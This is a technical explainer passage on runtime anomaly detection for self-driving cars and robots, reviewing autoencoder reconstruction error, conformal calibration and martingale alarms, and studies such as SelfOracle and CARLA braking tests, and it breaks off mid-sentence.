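$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log M_{t-1} - \delta),$$

where $M_{t-1}$ is the previous frame's capital. The alarm goes off when $S_t$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. The constant $\delta$ drains the total on ordinary frames, so a short burst of high errors fades away. With $\delta = 6$ and $\tau = 156$, frames with $\log M = 46$ each add 40, and the fourth such frame brings the total to 160. In one normal episode, the autoencoder redrew a speed-limit sign badly and the capital rose, but it fell again once the car had passed the sign.

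### The simulated braking test

Cai and Koutsoukos tested the detector in CARLA, the same simulator as in the driving example. A car travelling at 90 to 100 km/h approaches a stopped car from about 100 metres. A network estimates the distance from camera images, and a reinforcement-learning controller uses it to brake. They trained the autoencoder on 8,160 images with a rain setting between 0 and 20 out of 100, and used another 2,040 images as the calibration set. The rain affects only the images, not the tyres' grip.

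The rain stayed at or below 20 in 108 episodes and rose gradually above it in the other 92. The detector caught all 92, with these results for different settings:

| Redrawn images per frame ($N$) | $\delta$ | $\tau$ | False alarms in 108 episodes | Average delay in frames | Median computing time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 42 | 2 | 17.91 | 18.7 ms |
| 5 | 5 | 49 | 0 | 19.84 | 18.7 ms |
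| 10 | 6 | 156 | 0 | 18.65 | 37.4 ms |
| 10 | 10 | 106 | 0 | 19.30 | 37.4 ms |
| 20 | 16 | 250 | 2 | 17.63 | 75.2 ms |
| 20 | 18 | 240 | 0 | 18.46 | 75.2 ms |

A delay of 18.65 frames lasts 0.93 seconds, during which a car at 95 km/h covers about 25 metres. Part of the delay comes from the test, because the rain setting rises by at most 0.5 per frame and an image at 21 looks much like one at 20. Drawing more codes barely shortens the delay. With 20 codes, the detector also takes longer than the 50 milliseconds between frames, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the method as fast enough for real time.

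Zero false alarms in 108 episodes is encouraging, but the episodes are short. Cai and Koutsoukos describe one in detail, and it lasts 7 seconds. If the others are similar, the normal episodes total less than 13 minutes, and the result is compatible with a true rate of about one false alarm every four minutes. Cai and Koutsoukos also chose $\delta$ and $\tau$ by searching for settings with a delay below 25 frames, and they don't mention using separate episodes for this search. The false-alarm counts are therefore measurements from a small test, and the conformal guarantee for a single p-value does not extend to them.

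In another experiment, black lines painted on the road misled a network that steers directly from camera images. The detector went off in all 105 episodes with such lines, 69 of which ended in a crash.

### What the guarantee covers

The conformal guarantee limits false alarms on data exchangeable with the calibration set, but it doesn't ensure that the detector will detect anything abnormal. A detector that gave every image a random score would satisfy the same guarantee. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) adds that calibration on normal data can't rule out alarms in unfamiliar situations that the robot handles successfully.

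The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, point out that a user with an unlucky set can get too many false alarms for as long as the set is in use. If the calibration errors happen to be low, all later p-values will tend to be too small. The dependence between any two p-values is slight, but it builds up when a detector combines many of them. In the paper's analysis of Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values into one test, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5% for large sets when there are three times as many new observations as calibration observations. With 2,040 calibration images, a camera taking 20 images a second reaches that ratio in about five minutes.

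Kuang and Xia correct for this by computing the exact probability of each new rank given the earlier ranks. With five calibration errors, the first new error has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding them all. If it does, the next one has a 2 in 7 chance of doing the same, because the first result suggests the calibration errors were low. A martingale built from these probabilities limits the total chance of a false alarm, however long the monitor runs. A per-frame rule has no such limit, because its false alarms keep accumulating. The proof assumes independent observations, but video frames are not independent.

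### Successive frames and whole drives

Successive video frames are nearly identical, so if one shows a tree that the autoencoder reconstructs badly, the next 40 probably do too. A detector that treats them as 40 independent observations will overestimate the evidence. Calibration has the same problem, since 2,000 consecutive frames from one street may provide little more information about normal driving than a few dozen frames from different streets. Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge the problem. They built a detector that feeds successive frames into one martingale, but they note that its value would keep rising over a long sequence even in normal driving, so they restrict it to a short sliding window and assume that the frames within it are exchangeable.

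*Split Conformal Prediction for Dependent Data* (2022) shows that conformal guarantees still hold, though slightly weakened, if the dependence between observations fades over time and their distribution stays the same. Observations from a car that drives from a plain street into a leafy one meet the first condition better than the second, because the scenery changes. An alarm with a 5% false-alarm rate over the whole map could have a rate of 1% on one street and 20% on another.

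The usual remedy is to calibrate on whole runs. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) smooths the scores within each run, keeps only the highest smoothed value, and chooses the threshold from these maxima. The guarantee then holds even if the frames within a run depend on one another, as long as the runs are exchangeable. It is also more useful, because it limits the chance of any false alarm during a normal run.

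The drawback is that thousands of frames now count as one observation. Ward and colleagues had only seven calibration runs of a two-armed robot handling cables, and aimed to classify 85% of normal runs correctly. With a plain autoencoder's reconstruction error as the score, the detector classified an average of 80.6% correctly, with wide variation between random splits of the data, and recognised only 45.8% of failed runs. If the driving example's hour of images were cut into 60 one-minute drives, the lowest possible p-value would be 1/61, which is too high to certify a false-alarm rate of 1% per minute. Even that rate would mean a false alarm about every 100 minutes.

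Calibration can also fail when the alarm affects what the agent does. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports a test in which an uncertainty score decided how often a robot's controller made a new plan. The score was supposed to exceed its threshold 10% of the time, but it did so 15.6% of the time on ordinary runs and 33.3% when it guided the controller. The second rate was higher because high scores led to more frequent planning, and so to more measurements in difficult states. The driving example also uses the error to choose actions, so the images after an alarm may differ from those used to set the threshold, as when the car has just swerved and its camera views the street from an angle that doesn't occur in normal driving.

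Calibrating an alarm does not help much if the underlying score barely distinguishes unfamiliar situations from familiar ones. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) tested Cai and Koutsoukos's autoencoder method on simulated drives, with clear daytime weather as the normal condition. They used image-editing software to add fog, snow or darkness. The AUROC was 0.52 for fog, 0.53 for snow and 0.51 for night, barely better than chance. Kaur and colleagues were presenting a rival detector, so they had less reason to tune this one carefully. But AUROC does not depend on the threshold, so choosing a different one would not have improved these results.

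## Whether unfamiliar images are always redrawn badly

Kaur and colleagues measured near-chance AUROC values, which suggests that the autoencoder redrew foggy, snowy and dark streets about as well as clear ones. Training lowers the error on normal images, but no term in the loss raises the error on other images.

### A distant point with no error

A two-dimensional example shows what can go wrong. Suppose every training example is a pair of equal numbers between −1 and 1, so that all of them lie on the line $y = x$. An autoencoder with a one-number code can redraw these points perfectly. For a point $(x, y)$, the encoder computes the average $c = (x+y)/2$ and the decoder outputs $(c, c)$. The mean squared error is

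$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(x-c)^2 + (y-c)^2\right] = \frac{(x-y)^2}{4}.$$

The point (10, 10) is 12.7 units from the nearest training point and has an error of 0, while (1, 0) is only 0.7 units from the nearest training point and has an error of 0.25. The error measures the distance from the line, which contains everything the decoder can output. It does not depend on which part of the line the training points came from.

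Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that a linear autoencoder can perfectly redraw points at any distance from its training data. With a code of $d$ entries, the best linear autoencoder perfectly redraws every point on the $d$-dimensional plane that fits the training data most closely. This plane extends infinitely, so it includes points arbitrarily far from the data.

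In a VAE, the divergence term in the loss pulls the output towards the average training example. If a linear VAE keeps 99% of the signal, it redraws (10, 10) as (9.9, 9.9). The error is 0.01, still far below the nearer point's 0.25.

Nonlinear units do not necessarily help, because they may stop the extrapolation in only one direction. Suppose the encoder adds 1 to the average and passes the result through a ReLU unit, and the decoder subtracts the 1 again. The training points and (10, 10) still have zero error. At (−10, −10), the ReLU unit outputs 0, so the decoder returns (−1, −1) and the error is 81.

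Bouman and Heskes also trained small nonlinear autoencoders on artificial two-dimensional data. They found regions of low reconstruction error beyond the training points and between clusters, and reported similar failures on image benchmarks.

The proof shows that some unfamiliar images have a low error, but a camera might never record one. A decoder with a 32-entry code can draw only a tiny fraction of all possible 64 by 64 images, so random static would almost certainly have a high error. An unfamiliar street scene is harder to detect because it has much in common with familiar ones. An adversary can also deliberately choose an unfamiliar image that has a low error.

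*Rethinking Reconstruction Autoencoder-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zhou, 2022) gives two conditions under which the error is a valid measure of unfamiliarity. The unfamiliar image's code must lie among the codes of normal images, and the decoder must turn those codes back into normal images. If both hold, the decoder draws a normal image in place of the unfamiliar one, and the difference is visible. The point (10, 10) violates the first condition, since its code is 10 and the training codes run from −1 to 1.

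### How large a code to use

A decoder can also redraw an object that never appeared in training, such as a vending machine, if it can build the object from familiar edges and patches of colour. Whether the code keeps enough detail for this depends largely on how much information it can hold.

Mantegazza, Redondo and colleagues (2022) tested whether autoencoders redraw unfamiliar images badly in *Sensing Anomalies as Potential Hazards*. They collected more than 200,000 frames from a simulated drone in tunnels, a real drone in a factory and a wheeled robot in university corridors. They trained autoencoders on normal frames only and tested them on 13 kinds of anomaly. A larger code lowered the error on both normal and anomalous frames. The error best distinguished normal frames from anomalous ones at an intermediate code size of 16 entries, because smaller codes redrew even normal frames badly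 and larger codes also redrew the anomalies well.

This makes the size of the code hard to choose in practice. The error on normal images keeps falling as the code grows, so the designer cannot use it to tell when the code has become too large. Mantegazza and colleagues could find the best size because they had labelled anomalies to test on.

Bouman and Heskes review a debate about why autoencoders sometimes redraw unfamiliar inputs well. Some researchers attribute this to the network learning to copy its input, and later work found that a small enough code prevents such copying. But a small code does not prevent every failure, since the linear example has a code of just one number and still redraws (10, 10) perfectly.

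### Plain and low-contrast images

Simple images are easy to redraw even when they are unfamiliar. Zhou gives the extreme case of an image that is zero everywhere. A ReLU network without bias terms reproduces this image exactly, because it outputs zeros whenever its inputs are all zeros.

He extends this to networks that do add constants. Within one of its linear regions, a ReLU autoencoder computes $\Gamma x + B$ for an input $x$, where $\Gamma$ is a matrix and $B$ a constant vector. The size of the error therefore satisfies

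$$\|x - (\Gamma x + B)\| \le \|I - \Gamma\|\,\|x\| + \|B\|,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Inputs with small values cannot have a large error unless $B$ is large. The bound works in one direction only, so a large input may still have a small error, as (10, 10) does.

Chen, Yoon and Shao (2020), in *Task-Aware Novelty Detection for Visual-based Deep Learning in Autonomous Systems*, trained an autoencoder on images of real roads from the Udacity self-driving dataset and tested it on images from a model car driving indoors. The indoor scenes were new to the network but much plainer, and their average error was lower than that of the training images. Any threshold that flags such images for high error would raise even more alarms on ordinary roads.

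Fog could have a similar effect. Suppose it halves every contrast in a street scene. If the decoder reproduces the overall grey and its mistakes shrink in proportion, the squared errors fall to a quarter. A normal error of 26 becomes 6.5. The 8 by 8 pixel object that added 39.1 in clear weather now adds 9.8, for a total of 16.3. An obstacle in fog would have a lower error than an empty road on a clear day. A real decoder's mistakes may not shrink in exact proportion, but this effect could partly explain why the results of Kaur and colleagues' fog test were close to chance.

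A plain but unfamiliar scene can have a lower pixel error than a leafy street on a normal drive, because the error depends on how complicated an image is as well as how unfamiliar it is. The threshold applies to the total error, so it can miss such a scene.

### Thirteen anomalies on three robots

The robot tests show how much these effects matter for real hazards. Mantegazza and colleagues fed their autoencoders images of 64 by 64 pixels, the size used in the driving example. One version shrank the whole 512 by 512 frame to that size. The others cut many 64 by 64 patches out of a larger frame and averaged their errors, which preserves finer detail. All versions used the mean absolute difference as the error. These are the AUROC values for nine of the anomalies:

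| Anomaly | Whole frame at 64 × 64 | Patches from a 128 × 128 frame | Patches from the full 512 × 512 frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera defect | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Mist | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Wet ceiling | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Hanging roots | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Person | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| Water puddle | 0.63 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Screws on the floor | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Tape across the path | 0.48 | 0.17 | 0.25 |
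| Hanging cable | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The whole-frame version averaged 0.82 over the three datasets, and Mantegazza and colleagues call the approach successful for most anomalies. Anomalies that filled the frame were easy to detect, but the method did no better than guessing on tape, screws and hanging cables. An anomaly's size had little to do with how dangerous it was, since a drone can crash into a thin root and a screw can puncture an inflated tyre.

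Finer detail helped with some small anomalies, such as puddles, but made mist almost impossible to detect. A small patch of mist is nearly uniform, so the network redrew it very accurately, and misty frames usually had lower errors than normal ones. The network redrew the large-scale shape of the mist badly only when it processed the whole frame. A designer could run both versions, but would then need two thresholds and have two sources of false alarms.

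In a demonstration flight, a drone running the whole-frame version raised an alarm for mist and later for tape. The tape result comes from a single sequence, so it is weaker evidence than the AUROC of 0.48 on the labelled test frames. Mantegazza and colleagues also made that test easier for the method by leaving out frames in which the anomaly wasn't clearly visible at full resolution.

### Ground that a legged robot cannot cross

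Wellhausen, Ranftl and Hutter (2020), in *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection*, had earlier tried the method outdoors on a four-legged robot, which they drove through a park, a forest and farmland for about two and a half hours. They trained on 10,000 small image patches from places where the robot's feet had landed safely. At a different site, they collected about 500 patches of safe ground and labelled 500 patches of terrain the robot could not cross by hand.

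With colour images alone, the autoencoder had an AUROC of 0.39, so unsafe patches tended to have lower reconstruction errors than safe ones. Concrete walls and asphalt streets have very similar textures, as Wellhausen and colleagues point out, so a network that can redraw asphalt can also redraw a concrete wall.

Using other sensor data changed the result substantially. Depth alone gave 0.76. Combining colour, depth and the direction each surface faces gave 0.94, because a wall and a street face different directions even when their colours are similar. Colour and depth without surface direction gave only 0.64, less than depth alone, so adding a sensor does not always help.

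This is an imperfect test of the second premise, because the labels record whether the robot could cross the ground, not whether the patch was unfamiliar. The failure may be partly because a small colour patch of a wall hardly differs from the training data. The practical lesson for a designer is much the same, since the error can only reflect differences that the sensors record.

### Comparing something other than pixels

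Some repairs keep the autoencoder but change what the error compares. Structural similarity compares small windows of two images by their brightness, contrast and pattern. For windows with mean intensities $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, and covariance $\sigma_{12}$, it equals

$$\frac{(2\mu_1\mu_2 + c_1)(2\sigma_{12} + c_2)}{(\mu_1^2 + \mu_2^2 + c_1)(\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 + c_2)}.$$

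The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by very small numbers. They are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. Identical windows score 1.

This largely prevents a slight change in brightness from causing a false alarm. If the redrawn window has the same pattern as the real one but a mean brightness of 106 instead of 100, the similarity is 0.998. If the real window has a pattern with a standard deviation of 25 and the redrawn one is flat with the same mean, the similarity drops to 0.09.

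A blurred patch of foliage would score as badly on this measure as a missing object, because it also loses its pattern. Inside a large flat object, both windows are smooth, so even if their means are 100 and 150, the similarity is still 0.92 and only the object's edges stand out.

Chen and colleagues instead base their score on the parts of an image that matter for the task. Their first network predicts a steering angle, and an algorithm then maps the pixels that contributed most to this prediction. A second network takes this map, together with an internal summary of the prediction, and estimates how wrong the predicted angle is. It learns from images with known steering angles, some of them slightly altered to mislead the first network.

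Brightening road images raised both the controller's actual steering error and a score meant to estimate how badly the controller would do, but the autoencoders' errors did not reflect the change. The decoders may simply have drawn brighter roads. On images from entirely different driving datasets, the score did about as well as the methods it was compared with. It needs a known correct action for every training image, which a reinforcement-learning agent usually lacks. It also estimates the controller's performance, which is different from how unfamiliar an image is.

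Zhou has the autoencoder reconstruct the features that a trained classifier computes from an image, which omit much of the irrelevant detail. He used CIFAR-100 as the normal data and tested on five collections of other images. The baseline, an existing autoencoder with extra pressure towards a compact code, averaged an AUROC of 0.86 when reconstructing pixels. Switching to features lowered the average to 0.57, because classifiers tend to produce smaller feature values on unfamiliar images, and smaller values give smaller errors. Dividing each error by the size of the features raised the average to 0.96.

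Further changes to the autoencoder improved the scores slightly. The 0.2% false-positive rate given in the abstract for one test set comes from a variant with a reported AUROC of 0.913. These figures are hard to reconcile, since 95% detection at that rate implies an AUROC of at least 0.948. On the same set, the full method has a false-positive rate of 1.5% and an AUROC of 0.994. With a different classifier, the full method did worse than competing methods on several test sets. The approach requires a classifier with labelled classes, so applying it to a policy network's features would need separate testing.

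### Checking the code as well

The reconstruction error does not identify the point (10, 10) as unfamiliar, but the point's code does. If the training points are spread evenly between −1 and 1, their codes have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.58, so a code of 10 is 17 standard deviations from the mean. The point (1, 0) has an ordinary code of 0.5, so only the reconstruction error identifies it. A detector that uses both the code and the reconstruction error catches both points.

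Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, proposed this combination for images. The Mahalanobis distance generalises the count of standard deviations to codes with many entries. For a code $z$, with $m$ the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix of the normal codes, it is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-m)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-m)}.$$

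They report that the reconstruction error alone is insufficient and that distances between codes improve detection at little extra cost.

Distance from a single mean works poorly if the normal codes form several clusters, such as one for streets and one for tunnels. A normalising flow handles this better. This invertible network maps the normal codes onto a simple bell curve, so we can compute how dense they are around a new code.

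On colour patches from the legged robot, Wellhausen and colleagues raised the AUROC from 0.39 to 0.64 by replacing the pixel error with such a density. When the patches also included depth and surface directions, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.945 and 0.951. The density helped most where the pixel error was poor. But it could still be hard to use, since in one version trained on colour and depth, a threshold that let through 5% of unsafe patches accepted only 43% of the safe ones.

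Bouman and Heskes warn that distance and density in the code can fail to reveal an abnormal input, because its code can be close to normal ones. They also discuss a fix that gives the autoencoder a memory of normal examples to draw from. This limits what the decoder can produce, but it makes the network considerably worse at redrawing normal images and harder to train.

Another option is the density that the VAE assigns to the whole image, which takes both the error and the code into account, but this can fail badly. *Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites Nalisnick and colleagues (2018) among the evidence that VAEs and flows often give unfamiliar images a higher density than familiar ones.

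An image can have a high density without being typical. Suppose each of an image's 12,288 intensities is drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The density is highest for a blank image, in which every intensity is 0, and the natural logarithm of that density is about 6,144 higher than for a typical draw. Yet a random draw would practically never be blank. A plain unfamiliar image can likewise have a high density.

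Likelihood regret is a score designed to correct for this. The detector adjusts the encoder to suit a single image and measures how much the VAE's lower bound on that image's log-density rises. The trained encoder already suits familiar images, so the bound rises little for them. An image's plainness raises the bound both before and after the adjustment, so much of its effect cancels. The drawback is that the detector has to run an optimisation for every frame, and the camera in the driving example delivers one every 50 milliseconds.

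### Learning from examples of anomalies

A designer who has images of some anomalies can use them in training. Mantegazza, Giusti and colleagues (2022), in *An Outlier Exposure Approach to Improve Visual Anomaly Detection Performance*, tested this on 132,838 frames recorded indoors by a wheeled robot, with 16 kinds of anomaly, including open doors and sawdust. They compared the pixel error with a normalising flow on the autoencoder's codes. They also trained a version of the flow with a penalty for any anomalous frame that did not score higher than a normal one by a set margin.

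The pixel error had an AUROC of 0.67 and the ordinary flow 0.73. Training with the anomalous examples raised the flow's AUROC to 0.80. It reached 0.75 with just 64 anomalous frames, and more than about 1,000 brought little further improvement. An ordinary classifier trained on the same examples reached only 0.73 and did much worse when it had few of them.

Detection improved mostly for the kinds of anomaly included in the training. It improved slightly for other kinds, and only when the examples covered more than six kinds. The 0.80 therefore overstates performance on hazards that nobody anticipated, which are the ones a novelty alarm is meant to catch. Kent rejects such training, arguing that a collection of everything abnormal would have to be endless, and that if it left anything out, the detector would need a second detector to recognise inputs it was not trained for. The training can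 still help a designer who mainly wants to catch known hazards more reliably, but Kent's objection shows that it is not a general solution.

### Adding noise and removing it again

Diffusion models redraw an input differently. Training adds random noise to normal examples and teaches a network to recover the originals. To test a new input, the detector adds noise to it, runs the network and measures the distance between the result and the original input. The noise limits how much information gets through, as the narrow code does in an autoencoder.

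In the linear example, this can raise the error at the distant point. Suppose the training points follow a bell curve along the line $y = x$, and the noise is as large as their spread along it. The best possible denoiser then halves every position along the line, because half of the variation it receives is noise. On average, it redraws (10, 10) as (5, 5), which is 7.1 away, so the error grows with distance from the training data. A real network only approximates this denoiser and may still extrapolate badly in regions without data.

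Wang and colleagues apply the idea to offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded experience and cannot try new actions. They train one diffusion model on the recorded states and another on the actions taken in each state. If the error for an action exceeds a chosen percentile of the errors on the training data, they treat the action as unfamiliar.

Wang and colleagues argue that VAEs tend to average over distinct behaviours. Suppose drivers in the data pass an obstacle either on the left (−1) or on the right (+1). A model that outputs the average, 0, makes an error of 1 on both familiar actions and no error on driving straight into the obstacle. A VAE with a suitable latent code can represent both choices, but it may not learn to. In a simple one-dimensional navigation task, their plots show that a diffusion model's error separates recorded from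 unrecorded actions more clearly than a VAE's error does. They give no AUROC or other detection score for this comparison.

Their results for complete agents suggest a smaller benefit. Averaged over nine simulated locomotion datasets, the full method scored 93.2, and the best competitor, which also uses a VAE, scored 93.0. A version that penalised all unfamiliar actions equally scored 91.6, and an older method that does much the same with a VAE scored 91.4. The methods differ in other ways, so these scores don't isolate the effect of the detector. The inputs were short lists of joint positions and speeds, and a diffusion model for camera images would have far more to learn.

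## Whether an unfamiliar image means danger

Suppose an autoencoder reconstructed every familiar image well and every unfamiliar one badly. An alarm based on its reconstruction error would still go off at a new billboard, but not when an ordinary car ahead brakes hard. To treat the alarm as a warning of danger, a designer also needs premises 3 and 4: the policy performs badly on unfamiliar images, and this bad performance causes harm.

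### Four properties that can come apart

An image is unfamiliar if it is unlike the training images. The policy is unreliable on an image if it often chooses badly in situations that look like it. An action is wrong if another available action would have been clearly better, and harm is the damage that results. Each property can occur without the others, as these driving cases show:

| Driving case | Unfamiliar image | Unreliable policy | Wrong action | Harm |
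|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car keeps its lane beside a new billboard | Yes | No | No | No |
| On its first snowy road, the policy outputs little better than a guess, which happens to be right | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Fresh tar lines make the car swerve into an empty lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car does not brake for a vending machine in its lane | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| At a junction on its training route, where it often turns too wide, the car hits a parked van | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
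| An ordinary car ahead brakes hard, the agent brakes at once, and a lorry hits it from behind | No | No | No | Yes |

A perfect novelty detector would raise an alarm in the first four cases, only one of which ends in harm, and would miss the last two.

The alarm's usefulness depends on how often unfamiliar images lead to harm. Suppose 80% of alarms come from unfamiliar images, the policy acts wrongly on 30% of those images, and 20% of the wrong actions cause harm. Then 4.8% of alarms (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.2) come from unfamiliar images on which the policy causes harm. With a perfect novelty detector, every alarm would come from an unfamiliar image, but this share would rise only to 6%, because the other two rates depend on the policy and the road.

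An unreliable policy can still behave consistently. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* uses one detector for robots whose planned actions keep changing and another for robots that consistently take actions that do not solve the task. A car that drives steadily towards an obstacle is in the second group.

### What the autoencoder has no access to

The reconstruction error depends on the image, the autoencoder's weights and any noise in the code. If two identical cars run different policies, and only one policy was trained to steer around vending machines, both cars get the same error in front of a vending machine, although only the car with the other policy is likely to crash. The error would also stay the same if the designer changed the reward for a collision, and it would hardly change if the machine were a cardboard copy that the car could safely knock over.

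The policy and the autoencoder share only their training images. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) describes this as the main criticism of SelfOracle, an autoencoder-based monitor for self-driving cars. The shared images still give premise 3 some support, because both networks had little or no training on scenes that are rare or missing in the data.

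But the autoencoder has to reconstruct details that the policy can learn to ignore, such as the sky, so an unfamiliar sky may raise the error without affecting the steering. Grewal and colleagues also distinguish unknown conditions outside the car from faults inside the driving network, such as an unsuitable architecture or poor training settings. Such a fault can make the network drive badly on a street that the autoencoder reconstructs well.

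### Mistakes on familiar images

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how far unfamiliarity and error diverge in image classifiers. They define the scope of a classifier $f$ as the set of inputs that it labels correctly,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $\Omega(x)$ is the correct label. An ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set and accepts every input inside it. Another classifier trained on the same data will usually have a different scope, so it needs a different monitor. An out-of-distribution detector depends only on the training data, so the ideal one would be the same for both.

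One of their examples uses CIFAR-10 photographs at increasing brightness. The classifier labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, 80.4% at a brightness factor of 2, 55.2% at a factor of 3 and 37.9% at a factor of 4. Any boundary between familiar and unfamiliar brightness would be arbitrary. Suppose a designer sets it just below 2 and tests a perfect detector on 1,000 originals and 1,000 photographs at a factor of 2. The classifier makes 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened photographs. The detector flags 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but it also flags 804 correct answers.

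Guérin and colleagues repeated this kind of test with 27 collections of unfamiliar images and two types of network. They simulated a perfect novelty detector by using labels that showed which images were familiar. Some collections contained only classes that the classifier did not know, so every answer on them was wrong. On these collections, the perfect detector still caught a median of less than 93% of all errors, because the rest were on familiar images. It did worse on blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated images, and it rejected many correct answers. The figures depend on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test.

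One suggestion is to train the monitor only on images that the classifier labels correctly. One network mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. Excluding such images raised the average share of errors that a simple monitor caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

The same precaution may matter more in reinforcement learning. An agent may crash thousands of times during training, and an autoencoder trained on all of its images would learn to reconstruct those from the moments before a crash. The designer should therefore collect the nominal data from successful runs of the finished policy.

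A controller also needs a looser definition of scope, because many steering angles may be acceptable at the same moment. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) defines scope to include every input on which a model is acceptably accurate or safe. It keeps Guérin and colleagues' conclusion that novelty is at best a rough proxy for error.

### SelfOracle on three simulated tracks

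In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2019) count a driving network as failing when the car collides with something or leaves the road. They try to predict these failures with SelfOracle, a monitor that uses an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

Stocco and colleagues tested it on three driving networks, DAVE-2, Epoch and Chauffeur, which had learned to steer by imitating a human driver. In normal conditions, all three could complete several laps of each of three tracks in the Udacity simulator without failing. The researchers then added rain, snow, fog and a day-night cycle, and also combined the cycle with each kind of weather. Each network drove two laps of every track in normal conditions and in each of the seven changed ones, for a total of 72 simulations.

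They compared four autoencoders: a simple one with a single hidden layer, a deep one with five layers, a convolutional one and a variational one. They also tested an LSTM, a network with a memory, which predicts the current image from earlier ones. The baseline was their own version of DeepRoad, which compares features of each image with those of the training images.

To set the threshold, SelfOracle fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving. For one VAE, the fit had shape 15 and rate 392, which gives an average error of 15/392, or 0.038. The thresholds for nominal false-alarm rates of 5% and 1% are 0.056 and 0.065. SelfOracle averages the last few errors before comparing them with the threshold, which keeps a single odd frame from causing an alarm.

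Stocco and colleagues divided the recordings into windows of 30 frames, or about three seconds. An alarm counted as a detection only if it came in the window that ended 50 frames, or more than four seconds, before a failure. These are the results over all three networks:

| Method | AUROC | Failures detected (5% threshold) | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions | Failures detected (1% threshold) | False alarms in changed conditions | False alarms in normal conditions |
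|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variational | 0.924 | 77.0% | 11.9% | 4.6% | 55.9% | 5.2% | 0.2% |
| Simple | 0.907 | 72.4% | 10.6% | 5.2% | 59.7% | 5.3% | 0.2% |
| Deep | 0.911 | 55.9% | 6.1% | 4.5% | 11.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Convolutional | 0.864 | 3.6% | 0.5% | 2.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM | 0.915 | 9.8% | 0.7% | 0% | 3.5% | 0.2% | 0% |
| DeepRoad | 0.799 | 32.7% | 9.7% | 5.4% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 4.0% |

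The VAE was hardly better than the simple autoencoder. The LSTM had a similar AUROC but detected fewer than a tenth of the failures, because the fitted threshold was too high for it.

The paper's introduction gives a 77% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate in normal conditions, but its results give a false-alarm rate of 4.6% at that threshold. With three-second windows, that is about one false alarm a minute. The stricter threshold reduces this to about one every 25 minutes, but the VAE misses 44% of the failures.

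The alarms in bad weather are more relevant to premise 3. At the looser threshold, the VAE raised 1,432 alarms in these conditions, and 405 of them (28%) came before a failure. The other 1,027 also came in unfamiliar weather, but the driving network did not fail in the period that followed.

The 11.9% in the table also understates how much harmless driving looked abnormal, because Stocco and colleagues left out repeated false alarms, reasoning that the first one would already have triggered a response. The convolutional autoencoder raised no alarms at the stricter threshold, so it had no repeats to leave out, and its results include 16,242 windows that were not followed by a failure. The VAE's results at the looser threshold include only 8,649. If all the missing windows were repeated false alarms, the VAE's alarm was on in about 53% of the harmless windows, compared with 77% of the windows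 before a failure. That would be a much weaker link between novelty and failure than an AUROC of 0.924 suggests.

A smaller share of the VAE's alarms also came before failures when the driving network was better. The share was 33% with DAVE-2, which had 196 failures, but only 20% with Chauffeur, which had 121. The tracks and types of weather were the same, so the share probably fell because Chauffeur handled the unfamiliar weather better, which the autoencoder cannot measure.

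SelfOracle could predict failures about six seconds ahead, and its performance fell only slightly as Stocco and colleagues required earlier warnings. This surprised them, and they caution that the test may partly explain it, because they designed the injected anomalies to increase smoothly. Rain heavy enough to cause a crash was probably almost as heavy six seconds earlier. The test therefore provides little evidence about how early SelfOracle could warn of something that appears suddenly, such as a vending machine that comes into view around a bend.

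SelfOracle uses only camera images, so a designer could attach it to a reinforcement-learning agent without changing the agent, but its detection rates might be very different. The driving networks it was tested on imitated humans who mostly kept to the road, so a network that drifts towards the edge gets unfamiliar images and may make further mistakes. A reinforcement-learning agent has often drifted off the road during training and may have learned to recover. It can also drive dangerously on familiar roads if its reward favours speed too strongly. Fewer failures would then involve unfamiliar images, so SelfOracle would probably predict them less well.

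### A robot arm with unfamiliar boxes

In *Can you trust your Agent?* (2024), Haider, Roscher and colleagues studied a reinforcement-learning agent directly, though without images or an autoencoder. Their simulated robot arm picks up a box and moves it to a target. Its observations are 25 numbers that describe the box, the gripper and the target. They counted an episode as critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than 10 centimetres.

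They changed the set-up in five ways and ran the trained policy 100 times with each change. The last three columns show results for a detector that learns the normal dynamics and measures how badly it predicts the next state:

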